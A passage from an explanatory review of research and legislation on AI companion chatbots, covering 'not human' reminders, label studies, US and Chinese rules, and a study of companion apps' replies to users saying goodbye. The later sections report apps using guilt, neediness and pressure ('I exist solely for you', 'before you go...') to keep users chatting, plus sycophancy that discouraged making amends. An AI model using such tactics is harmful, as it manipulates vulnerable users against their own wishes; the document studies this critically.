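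*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. Only 439 of the 1,182 users returned for the second survey, although the researchers adjusted for the dropout. In both studies, people chose how much to use the chatbot, so unhappiness may have led to heavy use.

One of Guingrich and Graziano's results gives some support to reminders. People who attributed more human qualities to Replika also reported that it had a greater impact on their social lives, for better or worse. These qualities included consciousness, which people can attribute to something they know is a program. A notice that persuaded users that a companion has no inner life might therefore weaken the companion's influence on them. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and people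 who wanted company more were also more inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike, so the wish for company may explain both the belief and the impact.

### The case against reminders

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on laws that require a chatbot to keep reminding users that it is not human. They argue that these reminders may be useless or even harmful. Their reasons, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, vary widely in strength.

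The best-supported finding is that users already know they are talking to an AI. In several studies, people in relationships with chatbots knew their companions were artificial and became attached anyway. The British experiment with a campaign's chatbot found that people outside such relationships were similarly aware, even if they saw no label.

This doesn't settle whether reminders work, because people can know something without thinking of it when it matters. Most students in the warehouse experiment remembered that the closet was empty but still blamed the gas cylinders. A reminder could in principle help a user recall that the character is not human just as it tells her that nobody else understands her.

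Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them, tease them or spread gossip at work. A reminder that the listener is a machine might therefore lead users to confide more, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them.

There is evidence for the first two steps, but the last is a conjecture, and it fits poorly with the claim that users already know they are talking to a machine. If a user already knows this, a reminder can make her confide more only by bringing it to mind, which could also make her more cautious. Which effect the reminder has may depend on what she was about to say.

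The third reason is that reminders could hurt users. Some users take comfort from a companion but are sad that it isn't human, which researchers call the "bittersweet paradox". A reminder at a bad moment might make a lonely user feel more alone. This is plausible, but users' sadness that a companion isn't human is not evidence that reminders cause lasting distress.

The most serious concern is that a reminder might increase suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its reality. The evidence consists of individual tragedies. Campos-Castillo refers to a young person's final message. In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), she also refers to two teenagers who had written repeatedly about "shifting" to another reality. She says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles led to both. These cases don't show that a reminder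 has harmed anyone, but they are a reason to test reminders carefully on vulnerable users.

Neither author wants to abolish reminders. They ask for research on wording and timing, and suggest that a notice may do less harm in a light conversation than when someone is seeking comfort. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that researchers who study chatbot addiction are more favourable. They think reminders within the chat could help, partly because some users do not know that chatbots aren't real. This too is an opinion, not based on a test of reminders. For the emotionally attached users they studied, building relationships with people had helped most.

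### When a label makes people feel less heard

Labeling a reply as AI-written can weaken the emotional support it gives. In 2024, Yin, Jia and Wakslak published experiments on whether people felt heard after receiving a reply to something they had written. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people in these experiments generally found the AI's replies more supportive than human ones, but that this advantage disappeared when they believed an AI had replied. When both kinds of reply were accurately labeled, the AI's made people feel about as heard as the human ones did.

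The label therefore reduced, but did not eliminate, the feeling through which a companion might influence someone. Later studies found effects in the same direction. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which an AI wrote all the replies, which were then labelled at random. People rated replies labelled as human more empathetic, but rated these replies lower the more they suspected that an AI had edited them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as more empathetic under a human label than under an AI one (d = 0.27, confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42).

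These results seem to conflict with the sycophancy experiment, where the AI banner did not make people feel any less understood. Much of the difference comes from what the label was compared with. A person who receives an unlabeled written reply can believe that a human wrote it, and an AI label removes that belief. Everyone in the sycophancy experiment had opened a chat with something called a chatbot, so the banner added little new information.

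The label experiments are thus good evidence for telling people that they are talking to an AI when they might think it is human, but much weaker evidence for reminding companion users, who already knew this when they installed the app. The experiments also measured how people felt about a reply, and participants did not have to make a decision such as whether to apologise to a friend.

The AI banner in the sycophancy experiment is the closest test of such a reminder, but it stayed on the screen the whole time. A message that interrupts a long chat is harder to ignore and might have a larger effect, good or bad.

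### What the laws require

Without waiting for this evidence, New York passed a law in 2025 that requires companion platforms to tell users at least once every three hours that their companion is not a person. Higley quotes the law as also requiring a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion".

California followed later that year with SB 243. For adults, it requires a notice only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, platforms must tell minors that the chatbot is not human and remind them every three hours to take a break. The law also requires a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm.

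Sixteen states passed chatbot legislation in the first seven months of 2026. Many of the proposals follow California's model, with notices at regular intervals, referrals to crisis services and stricter rules for minors. The U.S. House of Representatives has passed the KIDS Act, which would require break reminders for minors after three hours. Two Virginia bills proposed a pop-up every 30 minutes, as well as whenever a user asks or the chatbot gives advice in a regulated field, but the legislature sent both for study.

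In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. Services would have to remind users that they were dealing with an AI when they first logged in and when they showed signs of over-dependence. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to suggest a pause. Companies offering emotional companionship would also have to provide an easy way to leave and could not obstruct users who wanted to go.

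These requirements rest on different ideas of what goes wrong.

| Requirement | Example | It can help only if... |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | California, for adults who might be misled | the user doesn't already know |
| The same notice at intervals | New York, every three hours | the user knows but loses sight of it during a long chat |
| Statement that the companion has no feelings | New York | the user thinks it has feelings, and believes the notice |
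| Suggestion to take a break | California, for minors | the user has lost track of time or wants a reason to stop |
| Reminder on signs of dependence | China's draft | the company can detect dependence, and dependent users respond to a reminder |
| Easy exit | China's draft | the product is making it harder to leave |

A user who calls her companion a program may still think it misses her. New York's statement about emotion directly contradicts that belief, so it seems better targeted than the words "not human". If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, it is also the statement most likely to hurt users. A break reminder avoids this problem because it makes no claim about the companion.

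The three-hour interval means that many users will seldom see a repeated notice. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat histories donated by 130 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The median user's history contained 47 turns in total, counting both sides of the conversation. At the average turn length and ordinary typing and reading speeds, that is about 15 minutes of chat. Some users talked far more, and they may be the ones lawmakers worry about most. But a rule based on continuous use will miss someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night instead of seeing friends.

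Detecting dependence looks more feasible than it once did. Nguyen and colleagues found that openly available language models could satisfactorily detect 12 of 14 signs of emotional over-reliance in at least one configuration. Of the 114 conversations that were not purely role-play, 63.2% showed signs of over-reliance and 10.5% showed visible harm to the user or her relationships. A pop-up triggered by a single sign would therefore mostly interrupt people who were not visibly being harmed, and the researchers recommend responding to recurring patterns instead. Even with perfect detection, the company would still have to decide how to respond, and telling a dependent user that her companion is artificial may be the least useful option.

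### Pressure to stay

The easy-exit rule addresses how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, which De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of real conversations from three chatbots, and were more likely to do so in longer conversations. An app can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

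The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, sending 200 farewells to each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified each reply, looking for guilt, neediness, pressure to answer, hints that the user would miss something, attempts to hold the user back and replies that ignored the farewell.

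At least one of these tactics appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for well-being, produced no such replies. The audit does not show whether the other companies intended these replies. A model trained on romantic fiction might produce clingy characters without anyone asking for them.

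To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot introduced as an AI companion. Participants then said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed (seconds) | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 |
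| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.46 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 63 | 1.59 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.60 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation significantly longer than the plain goodbye did. All the participants knew that Jessie was an AI, so the disclosure did not prevent the effect. The experiment can't show whether the disclosure reduced the effect, because it had no comparison group that believed Jessie was human.

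The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely. One person whose companion kept pleading told it, "You have been more than enough." People seem to apply the manners of human conversation even to something they know is a machine. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when the companion promised one more thing, and anger led them to write more in reply to every tactic. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain why they stayed.

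Most of these delays were short, and the participants were paid volunteers who had known Jessie for 15 minutes. An extra minute of chat does little harm by itself, but the tactics may have more effect in a real relationship. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), 16 young adults who had dated AI companions kept diaries and gave interviews. Their companions escalated the relationship quickly, expressed neediness, claimed to be "real" and pressed them to stay. The study can't show how common this is, because it had so few participants and some of them had posted publicly about their relationships.

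A notice could hardly counter "before you go", because users become curious within a second. Replacing the line with a plain goodbye removes the pressure, even for users who don't read notices. Changing what the chatbot says also works for sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments, also on interpersonal conflicts, in which a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to make amends than a more balanced one did. They suggest that models could offer several perspectives or ask questions before taking a side. In the e-book experiment, changing the chatbot's instructions also had more effect than a disclosure.

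JCOTS recommends several such changes for all users, including an easy exit and a default model that has limited sycophancy and does not present itself as human. Some companies have already made changes for minors. According to JCOTS, Google's chatbot has safeguards that stop it from expressing personal needs to minors or acting as their companion. These measures are voluntary, and outsiders have little information about how well they work.

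Companies have commercial reasons to resist such changes. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) found in a field experiment that giving a chatbot a relational persona increased the number of sessions by about 7% and total time by about 11%. Users also tend to prefer sycophantic chatbots.

In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells can also hurt companies, because they made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others. These effects were strongest for needy and coercive language. A company that cared only about keeping users could therefore drop the pleading and still promise one more thing, the tactic that held people longest.

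Rules about a product's behaviour are also harder to write than rules about notices. An inspector can quickly check whether a banner appears, but has to judge whether a reply is manipulative. The most common tactic in the audit was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, but a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" A rule against obstructing the exit would be easier to enforce if it specified what the app must do when a user tries to leave, for example end the chat after one goodbye.
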